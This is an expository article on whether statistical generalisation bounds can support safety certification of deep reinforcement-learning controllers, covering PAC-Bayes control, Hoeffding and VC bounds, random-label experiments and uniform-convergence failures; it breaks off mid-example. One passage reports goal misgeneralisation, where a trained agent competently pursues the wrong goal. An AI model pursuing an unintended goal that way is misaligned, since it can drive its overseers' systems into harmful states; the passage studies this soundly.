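# Generalisation guarantees for deep reinforcement-learning controllers, and whether they can support safety certification

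## What a generalisation guarantee for a controller says

A generalisation guarantee for a controller is an upper limit on how often it will fail in new situations, calculated from its performance in a sample of situations where it has been tested. Such guarantees come from statistical learning theory, the study of what can be inferred from a finite sample about data outside it. Researchers developed the theory largely for classifiers, programs that assign labels to inputs such as photographs. Robotics researchers have since applied it to controllers, including those produced by deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high numerical reward. Such a network can steer a drone or a robot arm directly from sensor readings, but its behaviour depends on a very large number of parameters, and engineers cannot tell from them what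 the machine will do in a new environment.

### Policies, costs and risks

The running example is a small drone from *PAC-Bayes Control* (Majumdar, Farid and Sonar, 2020). It weighed 75 grams and flew at two metres per second through a netted area containing large cylinders. Each flight lasted five seconds, and a computer on the ground sent the drone ten commands a second. A policy, or controller, is a function from what a machine senses to what it does. The drone's policy turned distance readings into steering commands using a weighted sum of inverse distances, but the definitions below apply equally to a neural network with millions of weights.

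A rollout is one complete run of a policy, from take-off to landing or the time limit. Each rollout takes place in an environment, here one particular arrangement of cylinders, and is assigned a cost between 0 and 1. For the drone, the cost is 1 if it collides and 0 if it does not. (The original experiment also assigned a cost of 1 to an unsafe landing.) Majumdar and colleagues use "environment" for anything external to the robot that affects the outcome, including gusts of wind or the shape of an object in a gripper.

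The theory then assumes an environment distribution, written D: a fixed probability distribution from which the world supplies obstacle fields. Nobody has to know what D looks like. The engineers only need a sample of n fields drawn from it. For a policy π, with C(π; E) for its cost in environment E, two averages matter:

True risk: R(π) = the expected value of C(π; E) when E comes from D

Empirical risk: R̂(π) = [C(π; E₁) + … + C(π; Eₙ)] / n

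If the cost is 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, the true risk is the probability of a collision in a new field, and the empirical risk is the fraction of sampled fields in which the drone collided. Engineers can compute only the empirical risk. A generalisation bound is an upper limit on the true risk, computed from the sample.

Both quantities are averages over fields, so a bound on either can hold even if the drone always crashes in some kinds of field. Suppose that one field in twenty has a very narrow gap, and that the drone crashes in all of those fields and no others. Its true risk is 5%, so a guarantee of "at most 5%" would be correct, but it would be of little use to someone whose warehouse has only very narrow gaps.

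### A whole environment as one data point

Most generalisation bounds are for supervised learning, in which an algorithm receives labelled examples, picks a hypothesis (a candidate rule for labelling), and incurs a loss when the rule errs. The proofs usually require the examples to be independent. A drone's flight violates this requirement if each sensor reading counts as an example. The fifty readings of a five-second flight depend heavily on one another, because every command changes where the drone goes and so what it senses next.

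Majumdar and colleagues avoid the difficulty by counting each entire environment as a single input. The "label" that the policy attaches to it is the entire trajectory, meaning the resulting sequence of states and commands.

| Supervised learning | Learning a controller |
|---|---|
| One data point | One environment, such as an obstacle field |
| Hypothesis | The function from environments to trajectories that a policy determines |
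| Loss on the data point | Cost of the rollout in that environment |

Each flight is now reduced to one number between 0 and 1. As long as the fields are independent of one another, a bound proved for supervised learning carries over with its proof unchanged. The paper is named after a PAC-Bayes bound, which applies to policies picked at random from a probability distribution, but according to the paper, the same reduction also works for other kinds of bounds.

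The step increases the amount of data needed. A thousand flights with fifty commands per flight contain 50,000 decisions, but they count as only 1,000 samples in the bound.

The reduction requires three assumptions. First, the sampled fields must be drawn independently from one fixed distribution, and the fields met later must come from the same distribution. Second, the cost must be bounded, so that it can be rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. If it were unbounded, a single rare field with a very high cost could dominate the average despite being absent from the sample. Third, the engineers must be able to compute the cost of any policy they consider in each sampled environment, either by simulation or by running the hardware. Majumdar and colleagues suggest using hardware for tasks such as grasping, where a failure does little harm.

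These assumptions are weak in that they place no restriction on the physics or the sensors beyond the ability to run or simulate them, and they require no description of D. Robust control, an older route to guaranteed performance, typically needs an explicit model of the uncertainty, which is hardly available for the full variety of obstacle fields a robot might meet. The third assumption matters more than it may seem to, though. The team computed the drone's costs in a simulator, using a model of its motion fitted to recorded flights, so their guarantee (at least 88.6% expected success, with 99% confidence) strictly covers only simulated flights. Applying it to the physical drone also requires the simulator to reproduce the outcomes of real flights closely enough, which the theorem does not establish.

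### Hoeffding's inequality for one fixed policy

The simplest bound applies to a policy that somebody fixed before drawing the sample. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, a textbook, derives it from an inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963. For independent costs between 0 and 1, the probability that the true risk exceeds the empirical risk by ε or more is at most exp(−2nε²). Setting that probability equal to a chosen δ and solving for ε gives the following: with probability at least 1 − δ,

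R(π) ≤ R̂(π) + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

Suppose the drone collides in 50 of 1,000 sampled fields and the engineers choose δ = 0.01. The margin is √(4.605/2000), or about 0.048, so the bound on the collision probability is 9.8%. With only two fields, the margin would be 1.07, and the bound would be vacuous because a probability cannot exceed 1.

The number δ limits how often the random draw of fields produces a bound below the true risk. If a great many teams each drew their own 1,000 fields and applied the formula to the same policy, on average at most one in a hundred of them would obtain such a bound. A team cannot tell from its own data whether this has happened to it. The number is not the probability that the drone will crash, and it does not describe this particular sample. Because δ enters the formula through a logarithm, lowering it from one in a hundred to one in a million raises the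 margin only from 4.8 to 8.3 percentage points. Halving the margin for a given δ takes four times as many fields.

The independence assumption is necessary. Seldin asks his students to construct identically distributed costs whose average is always at least one half away from the true mean. One solution is to toss a fair coin once and copy the result n times. The true mean is one half, but the average is always 0 or 1, however large n is. A thousand fields that are small variations on a single layout come close to this case.

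### Why the inequality fails for a policy chosen on the sample

Hoeffding's inequality does not apply to a learned policy evaluated on its own training fields, because the training algorithm selected that policy for doing well on them. Seldin compares this to choosing an archer for a competition by letting every candidate shoot once. Each poor archer has a small chance of hitting the bullseye, but if there are enough of them, one will probably hit it and be chosen.

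Suppose a drone policy that crashes in half of all fields is tested in ten. It has a 1 in 1,024 chance of completing all ten without a crash. If it does, the formula with δ = 0.01 gives an upper bound of 0.48 on its crash risk, which is false because the true risk is 0.5. For one policy fixed in advance, this error occurs about 0.1% of the time, well within the permitted 1%. Now suppose an algorithm searches 1,000 such policies, with independent results, and keeps the one with the best record. The chance that at least one has a clean record, making the bound for the selected policy false, is about 62%. With 10,000 policies, it is above 99.9%.

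Real policies are not independent, since two networks with nearly the same weights mostly crash in the same fields. The richness of the set of candidates therefore matters more than their number, as Seldin notes. In the worst case, the set is rich enough to contain a policy that recognises each training field, replays a safe path through it, and crashes in every other field. That policy has an empirical risk of 0 and a true risk close to 1. A milder form of this occurs in practice, where reinforcement learning in environments with too little variety tends to produce memorised sequences of actions that fail when the surroundings change.

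There are two ways to repair the argument. One is to prove a statement that holds for every candidate policy at once, and therefore for whichever one the algorithm picks. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, presents this as the task of a generalisation theorem. The task is difficult because deep networks offer an enormous range of candidates. The other way is to freeze the policy and draw new fields. *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) points out that Hoeffding's inequality applies to a predictor trained on a separate, independent data set, because that predictor was fixed in advance with respect to the new sample.

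### Four things called generalisation

Papers on reinforcement learning use the word "generalisation" for several different achievements, and a bound for one of them may be worthless for another.

The weakest form of generalisation is success on new rollouts in the same environment. In gusty wind, a drone may cross a field safely on one flight and crash on the next. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) distinguishes this randomness from what it calls the context, the seed or set of parameters that determines the level or task and stays fixed throughout an episode. A thousand flights through one field allow a tight bound on the collision rate there, but they count as only one sample of how the drone performs across different fields.

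The reduction in *PAC-Bayes Control* addresses success in new environments from the same distribution. A common benchmark for this is Procgen, a suite of video games with computer-generated levels. The standard protocol trains a policy on 200 fixed levels of a game and tests it on the full range of levels. Researchers often report the generalisation gap, which is the difference between training and test performance. The gap alone is not an adequate measure of safety, because a policy that performs equally badly in training and testing has no gap. The survey observes that a policy acting at random is likely to have a gap of zero. A drone that crashes in every environment also has a gap of zero. The guarantees discussed here put an upper bound on the true risk.

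Success is harder to guarantee under a shifted distribution, where the fields met in deployment come from a different source than the sampled ones. The standard example is moving from a simulator to the physical world. Papers use similar terms for settings with and without this shift. *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (2024) defines zero-shot transfer with training and test contexts drawn from one distribution, while *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025) defines zero-shot generalisation with two separate distributions. Only the first definition matches the assumptions of Hoeffding's inequality. A bound computed on D does not apply to another distribution without an assumption about how far apart the two are.

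Finally, a policy's skills may generalise to new situations without the policy pursuing the intended goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a Procgen game in which a character must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the training levels. When they moved it to random places, the agent still ran competently to the end of the level and generally ignored the coin. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the result.

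This failure can occur even when the bound is valid. On levels with the coin at the far end, "go right" and "get the coin" lead to the same behaviour and the same cost, so it is impossible to distinguish them using a sample of such levels, however large. An agent that had learned either goal would get the same low bound. The difference appears only on levels outside the sampled distribution. There, Langosco and colleagues argue, an agent that capably pursues the wrong goal can use its capabilities to reach arbitrarily bad states, whereas one that has lost its skills only causes accidents. But if the sample comes from the deployment distribution and the cost measures the intended result, a wrong goal that leads to wrong actions raises the cost like any other fault.

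### Explaining learning and certifying a product

Theorists and safety assessors want different things from a bound. Nagarajan (2021), in *Explaining generalization in deep learning*, lists three motives for deriving one: to explain why a learning method works, to predict how well a network will perform, and to find ideas for better training algorithms. He uses held-out test data to show that a bound can predict performance without explaining it. Hoeffding's inequality gives an arbitrarily tight bound with enough held-out examples, but this amounts to observing that the network does well on unseen data because it did well on unseen data. Theorists want to know how training arrived at such a network without access to those examples. Nagarajan therefore proposes that an explanation should use only information that was available to the learner.

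He therefore thinks even an absurdly large bound can be instructive if it rises and falls with the real error, for instance as the training set grows or the labels become noisier. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, were stricter, arguing that explaining generalisation logically requires non-vacuous bounds.

The dispute hardly matters to an assessor, who needs a small enough limit on the probability of collision and grounds for believing the assumptions behind it. A limit of 300% is useless in a safety case, even if it tracks the true rate closely. A limit of 1% from fresh test flights is useful, and the assessor doesn't need to know why the network flies well to use it. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) describes bounds derived from a class of hypotheses as almost always looser than the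 limit from a held-out set.

Bounds computed from the training data still have one practical advantage for certification, because they do not require any data to be set aside. *Tighter risk certificates for neural networks* (2020) describes its method as a first example of "self-certified learning", which uses the whole data set both to train a predictor and to bound its risk. That would be valuable in robotics, where data sets tend to be small and each new environment may have to be built or surveyed. However, according to *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates* (2025), the best such bounds for neural networks are still significantly looser than estimates from an ordinary split into training and test data.

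In these titles, "certificate" means a bound that holds with a stated confidence. Certification for deployment means that a regulator or independent assessor accepts that a system meets its safety requirements. To certify the drone on the basis of such a bound, they would also have to accept several claims that are not part of the theorem: that the sampled fields resemble those the drone will cross in service, that the recorded cost captures the harm that matters, and that any simulator used was faithful.

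## Bounds based on network capacity, and why they are vacuous

The classical way to bound the risk of a learned policy is to prove a bound that holds for every candidate policy at once. This bound gets looser as the capacity of the set of candidates grows, where capacity means how many different behaviours the set can produce. The bound is only slightly loose for small sets, but for neural networks it is usually so loose that it exceeds 1.

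### From a list of policies to an infinite class

Suppose that the algorithm chooses from a list of K policies drawn up before sampling. The probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities, a fact known as the union bound. If Hoeffding's inequality fails for each policy with probability at most δ/K, it fails somewhere on the list with probability at most δ. So, with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy on the list satisfies

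R(π) ≤ R̂(π) + √( (ln K + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) )

In the earlier case of 1,000 policies tested in ten fields, this corrects the limit for a policy with no failures from 0.48 to 0.76, but ten fields are too few to give a useful limit.

The margin depends on K only through a logarithm, so it grows slowly as the list of policies gets longer. *PEGASUS* (Ng and Jordan, 2000), a paper on choosing policies by simulation, uses a small grid world in which an agent receives one of eight observations and moves in one of four directions, which allows 4⁸ = 65,536 policies. With 1,000 sampled environments, costs between 0 and 1, and δ = 0.01, the margin is 8.9 percentage points for a list of this size, compared with 4.8 for a single policy.

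The weights of a neural network are real numbers, so the list is infinite and the formula no longer works. One remedy is to cover the set with finitely many small balls and treat each ball roughly as one candidate. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) applies this method to neural networks. Vapnik and Chervonenkis introduced another remedy in 1971, which is to count the policies' distinct behaviours on the sample rather than the policies themselves. Two policies that crash in the same sampled fields have the same empirical risk, so they count as one.

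A class of policies shatters a set of fields if, for every subset of those fields, it contains a policy that crashes in exactly that subset. The VC dimension, d, is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. On m fields there are 2^m possible crash records, each listing the fields in which a policy crashes, but a class of VC dimension d can produce at most (em/d)^d of them when m is at least d. For d = 10 and m = 1,000, that is at most about 10²⁴ of about 10³⁰¹ possible records.

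The true risk still involves infinitely many fields outside the sample. The usual proof replaces them with an imaginary second sample of the same size, and therefore counts records on 2n fields. In one standard form, the result is that with probability at least 1 − δ, true and empirical risk differ, for every policy in the class at once, by at most

√( (8/n) · ( d ln(2en/d) + ln(4/δ) ) )

For a fixed d, this shrinks towards zero as n grows. Theorists call this uniform convergence because the empirical risks of all the policies approach their true risks together.

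The VC dimension applies to costs that are either 0 or 1. The pseudo-dimension extends it to costs in between, such as the fraction of a route left unfinished. It is the largest number of fields for which thresholds can be chosen, one per field, so that the class can produce every possible pattern of costs above and below them.

Both dimensions describe the worst possible set of fields. Rademacher complexity uses the inputs actually sampled. Toss a fair coin for each input xᵢ to get a sign σᵢ of +1 or −1, find the function h in the class whose outputs agree best with the signs, and average that best agreement over all possible tosses:

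Rademacher complexity = the expected value, over the tosses, of the maximum over h of [σ₁h(x₁) + … + σₙh(xₙ)] / n

For functions with outputs of +1 and −1, a Rademacher complexity near 0 means the class cannot fit random noise on this sample, and a value of 1 means it can match any sequence of coin tosses. The bound on the true risk is the empirical risk, plus twice the Rademacher complexity of the costs, plus a margin like the one in Hoeffding's bound.

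### Early bounds for classes of policies

In classification, every labelled example can be used to test every candidate rule, but a recorded flight tests only the policy that flew it. Another policy might have turned left at the first cylinder, and the recording does not show what would have happened next. If each policy needs its own flights, the amount of data needed grows with the number of policies rather than with the logarithm of that number.

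Kearns, Mansour and Ng solved this in *Approximate Planning in Large POMDPs via Reusable Trajectories* (1999) for problems with a simulator and two possible actions. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, models an agent whose actions change a state that it can only partly observe.) Their method simulates both actions from the starting state, then both actions from each resulting state, and so on for H steps. This produces a tree of possible histories, and any policy follows a path through it. The same m trees can therefore be used to evaluate every policy, much as the same obstacle fields can.

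The capacity argument then applies. The m trees contain about m·2^H decision points, so policies of VC dimension d can make at most (e·m·2^H/d)^d different sets of choices on them. Taking the logarithm brings H down from the exponent, and the number of trees needed grows roughly in proportion to d, regardless of how many states the world has or how complicated they are. However, each tree can be very large. Fifty two-way decisions, one for each command in the drone's flight, would give about 10¹⁵ branches, although Kearns and colleagues point out that a local search over policies only has to simulate the branches it visits.

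Ng and Jordan removed the need for trees by drawing all the random numbers in advance. Each scenario consists of a starting state and a list of random numbers, which the simulator uses one after another to decide each gust or slip. Every policy is then tested on the same scenarios, and simulating a policy twice on the same scenario gives the same result. They proved that a sample size that grows only polynomially with the time limit is sufficient. Their use of scenarios is close to the modern practice of treating a whole environment as one data point.

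Ng and Jordan also found that a simple policy class is not enough for a guarantee when there are infinitely many actions, as with a continuous steering command. Their counterexample uses policies that each take one fixed action in every state. Each action is assigned a set containing half of the possible random numbers, and its outcome is good or bad depending on whether the next random number falls in that set. Every action is therefore equally good on average. But for any finite list of scenarios, some action has a good outcome in all of them, so the policy that always takes it appears perfect. To exclude this, Ng and Jordan limited the complexity of the motions that policy and simulator produce together, and required them to be smooth.

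In 2006, Bartlett and Tewari's *Sample complexity of policy search with known dynamics* replaced the smoothness condition with a limit on the amount of arithmetic needed to simulate one step. The paper also constructed a class of policies with a pseudo-dimension of 1 for which no method that uses simulated rewards to choose a policy can guarantee a nearly optimal choice. This can happen because applying a simple function repeatedly can produce a very complicated one.

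### A worked example

Take a policy network with 20 inputs, two hidden layers of 256 units, and 2 outputs. Counting the constant added at each unit, the layers have 5,376, 65,792 and 514 adjustable numbers, or 71,682 weights in all. Suppose, charitably, that the VC dimension of the class is equal to the number of weights. With δ = 0.01, the formula gives these limits on the gap between true and empirical risk:

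| Independent environments | Limit on the gap |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3.41 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.58 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.62 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.23 |
| 617,000,000 | 0.10 |

The bound is vacuous below about 3.1 million environments, even for a policy that never crashed in training. Bounding the gap at 0.1 takes about 617 million environments, or 98 years of flying for one drone at five seconds per flight. Accepting lower confidence would hardly help, because at that sample size the term containing δ is about 6, compared with about 770,000 for the term containing d.

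That assumption is generous because the capacity of such networks can grow faster than the number of weights. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017) studied networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. They proved in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* that the largest VC dimension attainable with W weights in L layers grows as W·L·log W, except in extremely deep networks. Their explicit upper limit on the VC dimension is about 2.46 million for the example network with one of its two outputs removed. With that value of d, a gap of 0.1 would require about 21 billion environments. The network's true VC dimension may well be lower.

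Even that figure is for a network that makes one yes-or-no decision, whereas a crash depends on a sequence of commands. Bartlett and Tewari's sample-size formula covers sequences. For fifty steps, a total cost between 0 and 1, and a simulator that needs no more arithmetic per step than the network, it requires about 5 × 10¹⁸ simulated runs.

A cruder argument, which just counts the possible networks, gives a tighter bound than the capacity formulas. A computer stores each weight in a fixed number of bits, commonly 32, so the network's 71,682 weights can take at most K = 2^(32 × 71,682) combinations of values. Putting this K into the union bound gives a gap of 0.1 with about 80 million environments. The result holds for flights of any length because it depends only on the number of possible networks, not on what they do. However, 80 million independent environments is still out of reach for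 most robotics projects.

Engineers could shrink the policy class instead. A policy with 30 weights and a VC dimension of 30 would need about 263,000 environments for a gap of 0.1. But Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) point out in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* that a small class keeps training and test performance close together without ensuring that either is good. A small class may contain no policy that can fly the course.

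### Networks that fit random labels

One might hope that training explores only a small part of what a network could represent, so that the relevant capacity is far below the nominal one. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested this hope on image classifiers. They took CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories with 50,000 training images, and replaced the label of every training image with a random one. They then trained several networks on the scrambled data with unchanged settings. These are the results without weight decay (a penalty on large weights) or random cropping of the images:

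| Network | Weights | Training labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | True | 100% | 85.75% |
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | Random | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | True | 100% | 76.07% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | Random | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1,209,866 | True | 100% | 50.51% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1,209,866 | Random | 99.34% | 10.61% |

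The networks memorised the random labels almost perfectly, and training took only a small constant factor longer. On ImageNet, with about a million images in 1,000 categories, a larger Inception network reached 95.20% accuracy on random training labels, and still about 90% with the usual regularisers (techniques meant to discourage memorisation) switched on.

When trained on random labels, the small Inception network had a training error of 0 and a test error of about 90%. Any valid bound on the gap between these errors that depends only on the architecture, the training procedure and the images must hold for this run, so it cannot be much below 90 percentage points. The same bound applies to the run with true labels, where the actual gap was about 14 points. Bounds based on the VC dimension or the Rademacher complexity of the whole class therefore cannot explain why these networks generalise.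 Nor can bounds based on uniform stability, which measures how far replacing one training example can change the outcome, because its definition covers every possible labelling.

The theorems remain correct. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) frames the argument in terms of model classes. If training could reach only a simple class, networks trained on random labels would have had high training error. Instead, they fit the training data and had high error on the test set. The class that training can reach is therefore not simple, yet the same procedure generalises well on real labels. This argument does not apply to bounds that depend on the labels or on the particular network that training found.

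Regularisation does not restore the explanation that networks generalise because their capacity is limited. Small Inception reached 89.05% accuracy on the test set with weight decay and random cropping, and most of that performance does not depend on them. However, Small AlexNet with weight decay failed to fit the random labels, which suggests that an explicit penalty can sometimes reduce the set of functions a network can learn.

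### Bounds from norms and margins

After these results, theorists turned to quantities measured on the trained network. Fitting noise might require larger weights than fitting a real pattern. If so, a bound that grows with the size of the weights could be small for a network that had learned a real pattern and large for one that had memorised noise.

The most prominent bounds of this kind combine the weights with the margin, which is the amount by which the score of the correct class exceeds the highest score of any other. If the margins are wide and the output changes slowly, small changes to the weights leave the answers alone, and many networks that differ slightly can count as one. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, give the general form for a network with L layers of width h. Apart from constants and logarithms,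 the limit on the gap is

( B · L · √h / (γ√n) ) × (product of the layers' spectral norms) × (distance from initialisation)

Here B is the maximum length of an input vector, γ is the margin, and the spectral norm of a layer is the largest factor by which its weights can stretch a vector. The distance from initialisation measures how far training moved the weights, and its exact definition varies between the bounds.

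The bound is large because it multiplies worst cases. The vector stretched most may differ from layer to layer, but the product covers the case where one input is stretched the most at every layer. If the example network has inputs between −1 and 1, spectral norms of 2, a margin of 1 and a distance of 1, the expression is about 1,717/√n. Even with the hidden constant set to 1, guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.1 then requires about 295 million samples. Controllers pose a further problem because a continuous steering command has no correct class from which to measure a margin.

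Nagarajan and Kolter found that some bounds grow with more training data even as the test error falls, which is a worse problem than large values. They trained networks with five layers of 1,024 units on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, until 99% of the training images had a margin of at least 10. As the number of training images, n, increased, the test error fell roughly as n^(−0.43). But the distance from initialisation grew at least as fast as n^0.4, and the product of spectral norms grew about in proportion to n. Consequently, two leading bounds, one by Neyshabur and colleagues and the other by Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky, grew at least as fast as n^0.68. Ten times as much data cut the error by about 63% but made the bounds almost five times as large. A simple count of weights avoids this problem because it stays the same as the data set grows.

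Training updated these networks' weights after every image. The problem was milder with larger batches, so such bounds do not necessarily grow with more data, but an engineer cannot count on more data to tighten them.

### A case where uniform convergence fails

One could try to tighten the bound by applying uniform convergence to a smaller class of networks, in the limit only those that training can produce. Nagarajan and Kolter constructed a problem in which even that bound is still vacuous.

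Each input in their problem has a short part that encodes the label and a long part that is noise. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The short part is 2y**u**, where **u** is a fixed vector of length 1/√n. The long part is D independent Gaussian random numbers, each with variance 32/D, where D is much larger than n. The learner is a linear classifier, which multiplies each component of the input by a weight, adds up the results and outputs the sign. Its weights start at zero, and it takes one gradient step over the training set. Its weights on the short part become 2n**u**, and its weights on the long part become the sum of the training examples' noise vectors, each multiplied by its label.

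The consequences follow by arithmetic:

- On a new input, the short part contributes 4y to the output. The noise in the input is unrelated to the noise stored in the weights, so the long part contributes a random number with a standard deviation of 32√(n/D). With D = 1,000n that is about 1, and the classifier errs on fewer than one input in 20,000.
- On a training example, the stored noise includes the example's own noise vector, whose squared length is about 32. The output is therefore about 36y, and the classifier is correct.
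- On a training example with its noise reversed in sign, the output is about 4y − 32y = −28y, and the classifier is wrong.

Reversing the noise in the whole training set produces a mirrored set on which the classifier gets everything wrong. Because Gaussian noise is symmetric, this mirrored set is as likely to be drawn as the original. A uniform convergence bound may exclude a fraction δ of all possible training sets, but it must exclude the same ones for every classifier. Each classifier has its own mirrored set, and when δ is at most 1/4, the bound cannot exclude enough of them. At least one mirrored set therefore remains, and its classifier has an empirical risk of 1 on it despite a true risk below ε. The bound on the gap between the two risks therefore cannot be lower than 1 − ε, even though every classifier under consideration is almost perfect.

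To get closer to ordinary practice, Nagarajan and Kolter trained a network with 100,000 ReLUs to separate points on two concentric spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.1. The test error fell as the training set grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 points. But when they moved every training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match, the network misclassified all of them. This result is empirical, since nobody has an exact formula for what the network learned. From both examples, they conjecture that training tends to find boundaries that are simple overall but have tiny distortions around the training points.

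### Objections and replies

The theorem concerns two-sided bounds, which limit how far true risk can be above or below empirical risk, but an assessor only needs protection against a true risk that is higher. In the example the error is in the harmless direction, because a nearly perfect classifier performs very badly on one unlucky sample. Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge that their result would not apply to a purely one-sided bound, but reply that existing techniques bound both sides and that even PAC-Bayes bounds, usually stated in one direction, are nearly vacuous in their examples. A one-sided bound over the same set of classifiers would be at most ε, but only because the construction excludes any classifier with a true risk above ε, so using it to certify a classifier would assume the low risk that the bound is meant to prove.

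Their claim also excludes training with explicit regularisation, such as weight decay. Their result does not contradict the classical theorem that a class of classifiers is learnable only if it has uniform convergence. Learnability requires success on every distribution, and *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) notes that uniform convergence can be necessary for that without explaining how one algorithm performs on one distribution.

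Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, accept the counterexample and propose a way round it. They apply uniform convergence to a simpler predictor, called a surrogate, that behaves much like the trained one, and then bound the differences between the two separately. In the linear problem, an obvious surrogate is the same classifier with its noise weights set to zero. Nagarajan and Kolter had already observed that this simplified classifier has a good bound, but objected that the bound does not explain the original classifier. Negrea and colleagues show that, in a related example, discarding a few bits of information about the training data yields a surrogate with uniform convergence, which gives a risk bound for the original predictor. They later corrected an error in their results on linear regression by adopting a stronger assumption. The method requires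 a suitable surrogate and a proof that it stays close to the trained predictor. They supply both for these constructed problems, but not for a working deep network.

Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro (2020), in *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning*, change the set of predictors over which the bound must hold. They study linear regression with noisy data and more unknowns than observations, where the smallest weights that fit the data exactly are known to predict as well as possible in the limit of large samples. Ordinary uniform convergence cannot prove this for any set of predictors, but uniform convergence restricted to predictors with small weights and zero error on the sample can. In the Nagarajan and Kolter example, such a restriction removes the troublesome pairs, because a classifier that gets the whole mirrored set wrong does not have zero error on that set. *Uniform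 Convergence of Interpolators* (2021) takes up the approach but describes the original demonstration as covering at least one particular noisy setting. For a controller, zero error would mean a policy with no failures in its training environments.

*Failures of model-dependent generalization bounds for least-norm interpolation* (2020) proves that any bound of a commonly used type that depends on the trained model must sometimes be very loose for the least-norm solution in linear regression. Ebtekar and colleagues (September 2026) list both negative results and positive indications, and conclude that it is still unclear whether explanations based on uniform convergence apply to practical networks.

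### A loose bound is not evidence of a bad policy

A vacuous bound is compatible with any level of performance. The small Inception network had the same capacity whether it was trained on true or random labels, and it fit the training set perfectly in both cases. Every bound based on capacity was therefore the same for both versions, although the one trained on true labels classified 85.75% of new images correctly and the one trained on random labels only 9.78%.

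Ng and Jordan trained a policy with 30 weights on only 30 scenarios to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal one kilometre away. Even if the policy's VC dimension was no higher than 30, the formula allows a gap of 3.89, which is too large to guarantee anything. They repeated the training ten times and tested each policy on 50 new rides. The longest of these 500 rides was about 1.07 kilometres, whereas policies in earlier work had typically wandered for about 7 kilometres before reaching the goal.

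The bound is much more pessimistic than the outcome because it must hold for every environment distribution, including contrived ones on which the network would generalise badly. The 617 million environments in the worked example are enough to guarantee a gap of at most 0.1 on any distribution. Far fewer may be enough on the distribution the drone meets, but the VC dimension does not depend on that distribution. A vacuous bound alone therefore gives an assessor no further reason to accept or reject the policy. PAC-Bayes methods have since produced non-vacuous bounds for some neural networks, including controllers.

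## What changes when the network acts in a feedback loop

A controller's commands affect what its sensors read next, while an image classifier's output doesn't change the next photograph it receives. The bounds in the previous section still hold if each whole flight counts as one data point, but a small error at one step can become a large one later in the flight.

### Dependent readings and mixing time

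Treating each run as a single data point wastes data when a machine runs for hours in one place. The alternative is to treat each reading as a data point and correct for the readings' dependence on one another, which requires knowing how quickly the influence of the starting state fades.

Suppose a drone patrols a warehouse and records ten times a second whether it is near a cylinder. Between consecutive readings, its status changes with 5% probability, whatever it was before. Over a long patrol, the drone is near a cylinder half the time. If it starts near one, the probability that it is near one t readings later is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9^t.

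The mixing time is the number of steps after which the probabilities of all states are within a chosen tolerance of their long-run values, whatever the starting state. The mixing time here is seven steps with a tolerance of 25 percentage points, a common choice, and 38 steps with a tolerance of one point.

The effective sample size is the number of independent readings that would give an equally precise average. For a long patrol with n readings, it is about

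n × (1 − 0.9) / (1 + 0.9) = n / 19

The 10,000 readings from about 17 minutes of flying therefore estimate the fraction only as precisely as about 526 independent readings would. The standard error is 2.2 percentage points, whereas 10,000 independent readings would have given 0.5. If the status had only a 0.5% chance of changing at each reading, the same patrol would be equivalent to about 50 independent readings. The extreme case is Seldin's coin, which is tossed once and copied n times, so its effective sample size is 1 for any n.

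This correction is hard to use in a guarantee because the mixing time depends on the policy. A drone that keeps circling one cylinder mixes much more slowly than one that visits every aisle, and a bound that assumes too short a mixing time will be too low. The bound behind PB-SAC, a reinforcement-learning algorithm built on PAC-Bayes theory, contains a mixing time. Even a long patrol of one warehouse counts as only one sample for a guarantee that covers other warehouses.

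### A data distribution that changes with the policy

*On the Generalization Gap in Reparameterizable Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2019) describes how the policy also affects the data used to train it. The reward function in reinforcement learning is fixed, but the distribution of episodes changes with the policy, whereas supervised learning uses a fixed distribution of examples and a loss that changes with the predictor. Every training update therefore changes the distribution of the next episodes, and the episodes already collected come from an earlier policy.

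The states a controller visits depend on its policy, but all the random numbers that drive an episode can be drawn before it starts, as Ng and Jordan did. If there are finitely many states, one can add a random number from the Gumbel distribution to the logarithm of each possible next state's probability, then move to the state with the largest total. This selects each state with the correct probability. Because the distribution of the random numbers does not depend on the policy, bounds based on Rademacher complexity and PAC-Bayes apply again, but they require an assumption about how strongly the dynamics react to small changes.

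### How sensitive dynamics enter a bound

Wang and colleagues assume that the dynamics are Lipschitz, which means that a change in the current state or command changes the next state by at most a fixed multiple. For example, suppose that a command sets a drone's sideways speed for a tenth of a second:

next position = position + 0.1 × command

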